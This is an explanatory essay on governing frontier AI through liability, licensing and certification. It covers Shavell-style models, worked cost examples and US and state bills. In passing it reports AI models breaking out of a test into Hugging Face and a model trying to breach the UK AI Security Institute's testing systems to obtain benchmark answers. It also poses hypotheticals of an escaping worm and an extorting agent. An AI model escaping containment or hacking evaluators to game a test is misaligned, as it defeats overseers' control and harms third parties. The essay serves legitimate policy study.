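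The nuclear industry's liability cap would do more harm in AI than in nuclear power. A trillion-dollar developer that owed no more than $16.3 billion would skip the $20 million precaution, because taking it would save only about $8 million a year in expected damages. The cap would make the developer behave like a company that owned only $16.3 billion. The nuclear industry's shared pool would also be hard to copy, because five frontier developers would each have to contribute $10 billion to cover a $50 billion disaster, and they might all have used the same faulty safety technique. Friedman's plan to make rivals cover unpaid damages has the same problem.

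Price-Anderson also has tiers. Reactors below 100 megawatts don't join the pool and need between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on their size and how many people live nearby. The federal government pays for damage beyond the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million. Grading by size makes sense for reactors because a small one contains less radioactive material, but a small AI model distilled from a large one may be almost as dangerous as the original.

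Other parts of nuclear law would be more useful for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators who fail to provide adequate security remain liable for harm caused by outsiders, and argues that AI companies should be responsible for misuse in the same way. This would help close the gap in the ARCH Act that lets a developer blame the terrorist who used its model. The paper also suggests that a liability cap could persuade AI companies to accept strict safety standards, but investors have already put enormous sums into AI without one. A legislature could require developers to buy as much insurance as the market offers, as reactor owners must, and still leave them liable for all damages above that amount.

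## Whether liability can replace licensing

The owner of a nuclear reactor needs a license and is also liable for accidents. Someone who cuts down a tree in their own yard usually needs no license, but has to pay if it lands on the neighbor's garage. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, explained such differences with four questions:

- Who knows more about the danger, the people who create it or the regulator?
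- Could those people pay for all the harm they might do?
- Would their victims actually sue?
- How much does each system cost to run?

Liability can replace inspection when a tree might fall on a neighbor's garage, because the tree's owner knows its condition better than an official could, can probably afford to pay for the damage, and is easy for the neighbor to identify. Cancer-causing chemicals are different, as Shavell (1983) explains in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Judging the risk may take medical expertise, the losses can exceed a company's assets, and a patient may never learn whether work caused their lung cancer.

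### A weather model and a frontier model

The table shows which system each question favors for a low-concern weather model and for a frontier model in the top tier.

| | Weather model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Liability | Neither clearly |
| Ability to pay | Liability | Licensing, for the largest disasters |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Liability, except for small losses | Licensing, except after visible accidents |
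| Running costs | Liability | Neither clearly, because the possible harm is so much larger |

The weather model's developer knows which shipping companies use its forecasts and how often they have missed a storm. An official would have to learn this separately for every product. Frontier developers also know far more about their models than officials do, but sometimes not enough to notice a problem quickly. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A public body that tests several companies' models may also notice dangers that one company would miss. Porcaro mentions a model that tried to breach the UK AI Security Institute's testing systems to find the answers to an impossible benchmark.

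The weather model's developer can probably pay for most of the accidents the model might cause, but no frontier developer could pay for the worst disasters its models might cause.

Frontier models also make it easier to escape a lawsuit. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose. Election interference may leave nobody with an injury that a court would recognize. Visible accidents are easier to sue over. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other harm, and that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* lists breached companies, their workers,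 customers and shareholders among those who could sue over such break-ins.

Regulators have to check companies whether or not anyone gets hurt, while courts examine only cases that end in harm. Shavell (2013), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, concludes that this makes negligence cheaper to enforce than regulation and lets courts look more closely at each case. If an official review cost $1 million a year, it would not be worth doing for a weather model that does an average of $50,000 of harm. It could be worth doing for the frontier model with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $50 billion in harm, because ensuring that the developer takes the $20 million precaution is worth $5 million a year to society.

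### Using a license and liability together

Shavell's model of joint use starts with companies that differ in how much harm an accident would do. Each company knows its own figure and decides how much to spend on care. Society would want it to minimize

x + p(x) × h

where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm. A strictly liable company minimizes

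x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is what the company owns. If some victims don't sue, or the harm is larger than the company's assets, the company spends too little.

A regulator can order companies to spend more, but in the model it can't tell them apart, so it has to set one minimum for everyone. That minimum is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous ones. If companies also face liability, the regulator can lower the minimum, because liability makes many of them exceed it anyway.

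Shavell gives an example in which the harm is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000. Without liability, a regulator would require each company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies also face liability, the best minimum depends on how strong the threat of damages is.

| Each company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best minimum spending | Companies that the minimum affects |
|---|---|---|---|
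| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

In the last row, liability adds nothing, because no company would spend more than the regulator requires. At the other extreme, if victims always sued and companies could always pay, liability would work perfectly and the regulator would not need to set a minimum.

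The minimum in the first two rows affects only the least dangerous companies, whereas tier schemes use licenses for the most dangerous. They differ because Shavell's regulator can't tell which companies are dangerous, and tiers are meant to identify them. A regulator that could sort companies correctly would set a separate minimum for each tier, and the minimum would matter most where the possible harm far exceeded the companies' assets.

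The $50 billion example shows what each system contributes. Suppose two developers each have a model with that risk. One developer has $10 billion in assets and the other has $100 billion. The regulator knows about the $20 million precaution, which halves the risk. The developers know about that precaution and a second one, which costs $10 million a year and removes another quarter of the original risk. The table gives yearly averages in millions of dollars.

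| Rules | Harm from the $10 billion developer | Harm from the $100 billion developer | Spending on precautions | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability only | 50 | 12.5 | 30 | 92.5 |
| License only | 25 | 25 | 40 | 90 |
| Both | 25 | 12.5 | 50 | 87.5 |

Under strict liability alone, the poorer developer takes neither precaution, because it can lose only $10 billion. The license requires it to take the precaution the regulator has listed. The richer developer would take that one anyway, and the prospect of damages gives it a reason to take the unlisted one too.

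Combining licensing with liability has an advantage only if the regulator knows of one precaution but not the other. If it knew of neither, the license would require nothing and the result would be the same as under strict liability alone. If it knew of both, the license alone would reduce the total cost to $85 million, and liability would not reduce it further.

### When courts are unpredictable

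Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason to combine liability with safety regulation even if every victim sues and every company can pay. Under a negligence rule, a company has to guess how much care a court will demand, and it may guess wrong.

Suppose the $50 billion developer thinks a court would find it careless 50% of the time if it skipped the $20 million precaution and 40% of the time if it took the precaution. Skipping the precaution costs the developer an average of $25 million a year in damages. Taking it costs $30 million, with $20 million going to the precaution and $10 million to damages. So the developer skips the precaution, even though it would save society more than it costs.

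A developer may also take too much care. Suppose it has taken the precaution but thinks there is an even chance that a court would still find it careless. It could remove that doubt by spending another $10 million a year on checks. The checks would prevent only $5 million of harm, but they would save the developer $12.5 million in damages, so it would pay for them.

A legal minimum helps when companies take too little care and makes things worse when they already take too much. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen's 1987 draft links too little care to great uncertainty about what courts will demand, as with genetic engineering when it was new, and too much care to standards that are well known but not quite certain, as with car accidents. Frontier AI is presumably more like early genetic engineering, which would favor adding regulation to negligence in the top tier. The minimum should be somewhat below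 the ideal level of care, because even a modest minimum makes companies expect stricter courts. They assume that courts will never accept less care than the regulator does.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, pointed out that the argument needs a further mild assumption to be complete. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, raised the bigger problem that the regulator in this model knows the ideal level of care and could simply require it, which would make lawsuits unnecessary. The argument also barely applies to strict liability, since a strictly liable developer doesn't have to guess what a court will count as reasonable care.

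### When some companies are richer than others

Schmitz also objected to Shavell's model because it relies on courts repeatedly making the same mistake. For example, if only half of victims sue, courts could correct for this by doubling the damages. Schmitz showed that if courts make this correction and all companies are equally rich, using both systems is never better than using the better one alone. A minimum only forces the safest companies to overspend when liability works, and liability adds nothing to the minimum when it fails.

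The result changes when companies differ in wealth. If many are too poor for liability to work and a few are rich enough, the regulator can control the poor ones, while the threat of damages makes the rich ones take more care when their own risk is high. The two developers in the table are an example.

But Schmitz also noticed that if a regulator can set different rules for rich and poor companies, it doesn't need to apply both systems to any one company. It could hold poor companies to the minimum safety standard and rich ones only to liability. In AI, this would exempt the largest developers from licensing, which would be hard to defend politically. It also wouldn't work for long, because a developer with $100 billion could pay for a $50 billion disaster but not a $10 trillion one.

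In all three models, care is a single quantity that officials can measure. That may be reasonable for the thickness of a reactor's walls, but care in AI development includes decisions about training data, tests and staff, many of which outsiders can't see. If a regulator ordered a company to look for precautions that nobody has thought of, it couldn't easily check whether the company had tried. The models therefore probably understate how much liability adds.

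### Liability first

Weil is the best-known defender of the view that liability should be the main way to govern AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes this as making liability the central pillar of AI governance. He means liability strengthened by his proposals on insurance and punitive damages.

Weil argues that licensing would require officials to separate acceptable from unacceptable models while experts disagree about whether the risk is enormous or imaginary, which they can't do. A political fight over the rules could leave them either uselessly weak or far too strict. In *The case for AI liability*, he adds that a developer has little reason to keep improving a system once it is approved, whereas liability continues for as long as the model is in use. Strict liability also avoids much of the trouble with different state laws,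 because a developer doesn't have to look up a list of required precautions in each state.

The 2026 break-ins brought this view more attention. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, proposed treating advanced AI like dynamite, with the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable. State legislatures could do this without first settling what safe AI development looks like. He concedes that courts have normally reserved this kind of liability for physical harm, and that his proposal would not ease fears of human extinction. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues on grounds of fairness that the companies hoping to earn vast revenues from AI should carry the risk, not society.

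Weil (2026) thinks existing law isn't enough, though the White House wants to rely on it (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*).

### Liability as a backup

van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they could have only one of the two, though they want both. They see tort law as a stopgap until Congress acts and as a useful supplement afterwards.

They agree with Weil that courts can adapt to cases that rule-makers did not foresee, and that a company would find it harder to influence judges in 50 states than one agency in Washington. They also agree that damages give companies a reason to obey safety rules when inspectors would struggle to notice a breach.

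But they think lawsuits are too slow and uncertain to be the main safeguard. A claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle, so courts produce few rulings to guide other developers. Judges sometimes find reasons to limit a company's liability when the damages would be enormous. Negligence liability can even make developers less careful, because a company that investigates a danger and records its findings may be creating evidence against itself, whereas a regulator can require the investigation.

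In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical company that asks its new model to write a computer worm as a test of its abilities. The worm escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world. Something similar happened two years later, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test, although they did much less damage. van der Merwe and colleagues thought existing negligence law could plausibly make the company in their example liable. They may be right, but a negligence suit could begin only after the worm had spread.

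### Licensing first

People who put licensing ahead of liability point to deaths and other harms that money can't repair, which an official can prevent by refusing a permit. This argument is strongest for the top tier and fairly weak for the others, where most injuries are limited and victims can sue.

There is some formal support for keeping regulation alongside liability. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* found that negligence liability alone can fail when victims receive only partial compensation, as after a death or serious injury, and that adding regulation may then be best. However, the result concerns people who can reduce their own exposure to the danger, and most bystanders can do little to avoid the risks of a frontier model.

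Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue for two-stage regulatory approval. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system immediately or must try it out on a limited group. After a trial, the regulator either allows a wider release or has the system withdrawn, based on the results. Companies already do something similar voluntarily, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. But in their model, an unregulated developer tests systems on too many people and later releases some that it should withdraw, because most of the harm falls on others.

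After the break-ins, JAMS's *AI on AI Incidents* made the more practical argument that even a large award of damages does nothing to prevent the next incident unless somebody changes how companies test models, contain them and warn each other. Companies may already be building the causes of that incident into their next systems. JAMS sells dispute resolution services, so it has an interest in alternatives to court. Deterrence also matters more than the paper allows, since a company that has just paid a large award has a good reason to change its tests, although it would do so only after an accident.

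### Neither

Some critics think both systems would do more harm than good. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules in 2025. According to Weil's reply, Frazier feared that small developers would struggle with dozens of different state liability laws. He also thought it was too early to let judges decide what careful AI development requires, because society hasn't settled its expectations and courts lack the expertise.

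Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of litigation discourages new companies and useful inventions. Their remedy is more regulation, with officials setting safety standards in advance and reducing, or sometimes removing, the liability of companies that meet them.

Some opponents of licensing see it as a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts are very suspicious of such bans. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that the government couldn't require a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, to get a license before publishing encryption software online. The full court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules, and the question remained open. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could make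 a similar argument. The government could reply that weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, and that it is regulating what the model can do. A permit requirement for training a model or running it as a service would be easier to defend. Liability for harm already done would avoid most of the prior restraint problem.

### Whose estimate of the risk counts

Liability can work despite disagreement about the danger, as Weil says, but not if the developer underestimates it. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, shows that under strict liability the level of precaution depends on the injurer's beliefs. Franzoni finds that if the injurer is more optimistic than the victim, the best rule is strict liability with damages greater than the harm.

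The necessary damages could be so large that few companies could pay them. A developer that puts the chance of a $50 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would have to expect damages of $400 billion, eight times the harm, for the $20 million precaution to seem worth buying.

The developers most eager to release models may be the ones that underestimate the danger. Suppose ten companies could build the same model and their guesses about its risk differ at random. The company with the lowest guess is the most likely to release it, even if the average guess is right. van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated what the prize is worth. They would therefore require certain precautions from every developer of a sufficiently powerful model, whatever that developer believes about its own risk.

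Guerreiro and colleagues include the same optimism in their model. If developers and society agree about the danger, making developers pay for the harm leads to the right decisions. If developers are more optimistic than society, they still release systems too readily. Charging them in advance doesn't work either unless the regulator knows what they believe, and they have reason to lie about it.

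However, the model measures success by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too fearful, two-stage approval will keep useful systems off the market and still count as the best outcome. The main case also assumes that a company can withdraw a system after a bad trial, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. In an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found instead that neither official approval nor compulsory testing was enough, but that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best result when tests were cheap, even if developers couldn't pay for all the harm. The difference between the versions shows how much the case for licensing depends on the assumptions.

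Officials can also be wrong because the industry has influenced them. *Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare* compared regulators that companies can influence with a system that makes insurers or lenders liable for a company's accidents. Either could be better, depending on factors such as the cost of precautions and how much they reduce the risk. Nobody has reliable figures on these factors for frontier AI.

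### Would a license have prevented the 2026 break-ins?

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face doesn't clearly favor either liability or licensing. Negligence law already applied to OpenAI, but it still let its models reach the outside world during the test. This is only weak evidence against liability, because the damage was slight and nobody could be sure how a court would treat it. Strict liability with clear rules about financial loss might have made OpenAI more careful.

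A license for releasing models would not have helped, because one of the models involved was unreleased and the accident happened during a test. Requiring more evidence before release may even lead companies to run more dangerous tests. A licensing law would have to cover training and internal use too, as the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill does with its separate permits for training a model and possessing its weights. It could then require developers to cut tests off from the internet, keep records of what their agents do and report a suspected escape immediately. These conditions are easy to write now that the accident has happened, but it is much less certain that an official would have thought of them in June 2026.

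## How a permit or certificate affects a lawsuit

A developer with official approval for a model may still have to pay when the model hurts someone, depending on what the legislature wrote about lawsuits. Proposals for AI differ widely on this.

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to extort money from the owner of an ice rink. The agent works alone for several hours, breaks into the controls of the refrigeration system during a hockey game and causes an ammonia leak. One spectator, a teacher, suffers lung damage and loses $400,000 in medical bills and wages. The agent runs on a frontier model. A staffing mistake had cut the developer's checks for misuse from daily to weekly, which was careless but not reckless. The leak seriously injures 60 people in one version of the accident and 600 in the other.

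### How courts treat safety rules

A driver who runs a red light and hits someone usually can't argue that running it was reasonable. In most American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself, or negligence per se, if the law exists to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. If a permit required an AI developer to run daily checks and the developer skipped them, a person harmed by the model could use this rule against the developer.

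Lacking a permit may matter less in a lawsuit than breaking the conditions of one. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman said that an unlicensed chiropractor had paralyzed her, and New York's highest court held that she still had to prove careless treatment. A court could similarly decide that training a model without a permit doesn't prove that the developer trained it carelessly.

Complying with regulations usually helps a defendant less than violating them hurts. A driver who keeps to the speed limit on an icy road can still be careless, so a jury may treat compliance as evidence of care, but not as conclusive evidence. A legislature can change this with a regulatory compliance defense, which protects companies that followed the rules. Michigan adopted one in 1995 that barred most injury suits over drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and repealed it in 2023.

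Federal law can also override, or preempt, state law, which is the source of most injury claims. In 1996, Charles Riegel's doctor inflated a balloon catheter in his artery beyond the pressure on its label. It burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The FDA had approved the catheter after a full review, and the federal statute on medical devices forbids states to add their own safety requirements. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the duties behind ordinary negligence and strict liability claims were such requirements. Riegel's widow therefore lost those claims, regardless of how strong her evidence about the design was. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's requirements.

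Whether an approval blocks a lawsuit depends on the statute as well as the approval itself. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who had lost an arm after an injection kept her award although the FDA had approved the drug's label, because Congress had not written a clause for prescription drugs like the one that blocks some suits over medical devices. Even under the device clause, the Court allowed suits in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared mainly for its similarity to older devices. That kind of review took about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a full one.

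### A permit with full liability

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would require permits and make developers strictly liable. thezvi's summary of the draft's liability rules mentions no defense for developers that hold a permit. The teacher would have to prove that the agent caused her injuries, but not that the developer was careless. The developer might use its permit to argue against punitive damages or to claim the draft's exception for bona fide errors. The Center's announcement of its 2025 bill doesn't explain what a permit would do in court.

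Official review could help the teacher more than the developer, because it creates records. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main frontier AI bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor to report at least every six months on weaknesses in their safety measures and recommend fixes. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and both the developer and the auditor would keep the full report for at least five years. If an auditor had recommended daily checks in March and the developer had refused, the teacher would have strong evidence of negligence, and perhaps of recklessness.

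The bill exempts these reports from public records requests to the government, but that wouldn't normally stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports have more protection. The law bars their use as evidence in suits for damages, to keep the board's investigations separate from questions of blame. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule, so developers may be less candid with their auditors.

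The bill would also shield the auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. An auditor that carelessly missed the problem would therefore probably be immune if the leak seriously injured 60 people, but not if it seriously injured 40.

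### Approval that lowers the standard

In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, an approved safety case can move a developer from strict liability back to liability for fault. A teacher suing the developer would then have to prove, for example, that its weekly checks were careless. If the developer had promised daily checks in the safety case, she could use that as evidence. But the developer could tell the jury that an agency, or an auditor accredited by one, had accepted its safety measures.

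She might also want to prove that the developer hid a bad test result to get the approval, but a court might not let her. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients couldn't use state law to sue a company's consultant for deceiving the FDA, because policing such fraud was the agency's job. A statute based on Aguirre's plan should therefore say that a developer loses its safe harbor if it withheld important facts, and that victims may prove this in court.

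*Keep the Future Human* leaves it to companies, nonprofits and agencies to work out how courts should treat a developer that never claimed a safe harbor in advance. A developer that could claim one after an accident would have less reason to submit to review beforehand.

### Protection in exchange for certification

Hyperdimensional's Dean Ball has proposed a stronger reward for review. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorize competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. The teacher would probably have no claim against a certified developer, because a customer had told the agent to commit extortion. She could sue the criminal,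 but she would recover damages only if he were found and could pay.

Certification would not protect a company from liability for every accident. Ball says that if a model escaped from an OpenAI test and defrauded strangers, the company could and likely should face liability. OpenAI's 2026 attack on Hugging Face resembles that example, so certification would presumably not have protected the company.

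Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A power company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer uses its electricity to commit a crime. He argues that people can misuse intelligence in so many ways that courts would struggle to say which harms a developer couldn't have foreseen. He notes that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal compensation program for vaccine injuries. But power and telephone companies can't easily tell what their customers are doing, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse and refuse requests. Those companies also face compulsory regulation, while the certification Ball proposes is voluntary.

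An early version of California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would similarly have given developers certified by private bodies a defense against claims for injury and property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, was the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional shield for AI developers with a duty to disclose information about training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Congress hasn't passed the bill. Its shield would cover errors by AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients, so it wouldn't affect the teacher. But if a doctor had approved the fatal doses, the families of the online clinic's 60 patients might be able to sue only the doctor.

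### More protection for larger disasters

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would shield developers only in cases of "critical harm", which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The agent at the ice rink probably meets the condition on human intervention because it worked alone, though the teacher could argue that the criminal's instruction was a meaningful intervention.

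Under SB 3444, if every victim lost $400,000, a careless developer would owe $39.6 million for 99 serious injuries but nothing for 100, or even for 600, when the losses would total $240 million. The developer would therefore have a reason to prove that the 100th injury happened. Under the ARCH Act, a developer instead has a reason to dispute the injury that brings the total to the threshold for catastrophic harm.

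The shield also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. A startup whose small model caused the same leak would be fully liable. SB 3444 therefore reverses the usual practice of raising liability with risk in two ways, since it protects only the developers of the largest models and does so in the largest disasters.

The bill would require little of a developer in return. The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it must publish a safety protocol and a report on the model. The protocol summarizes how the developer tests for dangers and reduces them, but the bill sets no minimum level of safety. The developer has to follow the protocol only until the model's release, so the later cut from daily to weekly checks apparently wouldn't end the shield. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify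 by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, whether or not the agency approves them.

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB 3444 as a way to reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Lior said that proving intent would be very hard in an AI case, and Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". The bill never got out of committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the legislature's record.

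### Whether shields weaken care

The main objection to liability shields is that a protected developer will take less care. Defenders reply that few companies would volunteer for review without a reward. Both can be right, depending on what a developer must do to qualify for protection.

The developer in the earlier example skips the $20 million precaution because it can't predict what a court will demand. Suppose all the harm would come from misuse. Skipping the precaution costs the developer an average of $25 million a year, while taking it costs $30 million. Suppose also that a private body charges $2 million a year for certification and requires the precaution. Certification removes the damages, so the developer would pay only $22 million a year for the precaution and the fee. It signs up, and the average harm falls from $50 million a year to $25 million.

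SB 3444 wouldn't have this effect because it doesn't require the precaution. If the documents cost $1 million a year, the developer would publish them, skip the precaution and owe nothing unless a court found it reckless.

Even a good certifier can't require precautions it doesn't know about, and a developer shielded from liability has less reason to look for them. Victims would also bear the remaining $25 million of average harm. A legislature could reduce both problems by protecting certified developers only from punitive damages, or by presuming that they were careful but letting victims show otherwise.

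The number of companies that would volunteer for certification depends on how much liability they would face without it. If courts judged negligence perfectly, a careful developer would owe nothing, so it would gain nothing from a liability shield. Under strict liability, the shield would save the same developer $25 million a year. Careful companies should therefore be more likely to volunteer if those that stay out are strictly liable.

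The SAFETY Act of 2002 shows that companies will submit to review in exchange for protection. It limits the liability of companies that sell antiterrorism products and services approved by the Department of Homeland Security, and the department has approved hundreds. After a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking courts to rule that the act protected it because the department had approved its security contractor's services. MGM later agreed to settle for up to $800 million, so the courts never decided whether the act protected it.

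But governments can also make review compulsory. Illinois did so in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The law gives victims no new right to sue (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*), but it also gives the companies no liability shield like the one in SB 3444. Their support is evidence that leading developers will accept audits without a shield, though they may have preferred this law to a stricter one.

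Liability may also be needed to make reviews effective. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework in which a federal body would have to test models before release but couldn't block them. The institute argued that the framework's other duties needed to be backed by liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor.

### Liability without approval

The ARCH Act requires no permit or certificate, so a developer has no official approval to show the jury. If the leak injured 600 people, the teacher wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless, though the developer could still blame the criminal. If it injured 60, she would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law, without permit conditions or compulsory audits to support her case.

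The table shows what the teacher would need to win damages from the developer.

| Arrangement | 60 people injured | 600 people injured |
|---|---|---|
| Permit and full liability (Center for AI Policy, 2024) | Proof that the agent caused her injury | The same |
| Approved safety case (*Keep the Future Human*) | Proof of carelessness | The same |
| Certification (Ball) | Probably no claim, because a customer misused the model | The same |
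| Disclosure (SB 3444) | Proof of carelessness | Proof of intent or recklessness |
| No approval (ARCH Act) | Proof of carelessness or a defect | Proof that the model caused her injury |

### The federal proposals of late 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*). It sets three tiers of duties based on a developer's revenue, its spending on AI, and training compute. Developers wouldn't need approval before each release, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fines would reach $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million a day for defying a suspension. The bill doesn't create a new right to damages for victims or give developers a liability shield or compliance defense.

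It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers involving outside audits, incident reports or disclosure about catastrophic risks. The laws it targets include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. That exception should protect the teacher's negligence claim from the argument that defeated Riegel's widow.

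The exception wouldn't protect the ARCH Act or Rhode Island's H 5224, because both target AI developers. Both would probably survive anyway, since damages aren't one of the three areas. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill is more vulnerable because it lets courts count missing test records against a developer, and a developer could argue that this is a state disclosure rule.

Trahan also wrote the CLAIM Act draft, which Wu says would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. If Congress passed both bills, large developers would face mandatory audits and strict liability for their agents. This would resemble the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, but without permits.

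Anthropic's leaked draft bill also focuses on preventing harm. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a dangerous model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which mentions no rule on damages. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause because it was "not precise enough". In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside testing and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Those measures would apply before anyone was hurt, so their effect on the teacher's claim would depend on what a bill said about state law.

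A Senate proposal could affect the teacher more directly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would create a federal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text when Stan wrote in September. If the bill overrode state tort claims as well as AI statutes, and victims couldn't sue for a breach of the federal duty, she could be left with no claim. The Trump America AI Act draft would be safer for her because it lets states give people greater protection and may leave general state law in force, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

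Law360 describes Trahan's draft, but not Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for catastrophic risks, as making it easier to sue developers.

Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who will control both chambers in the next Congress, are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability.
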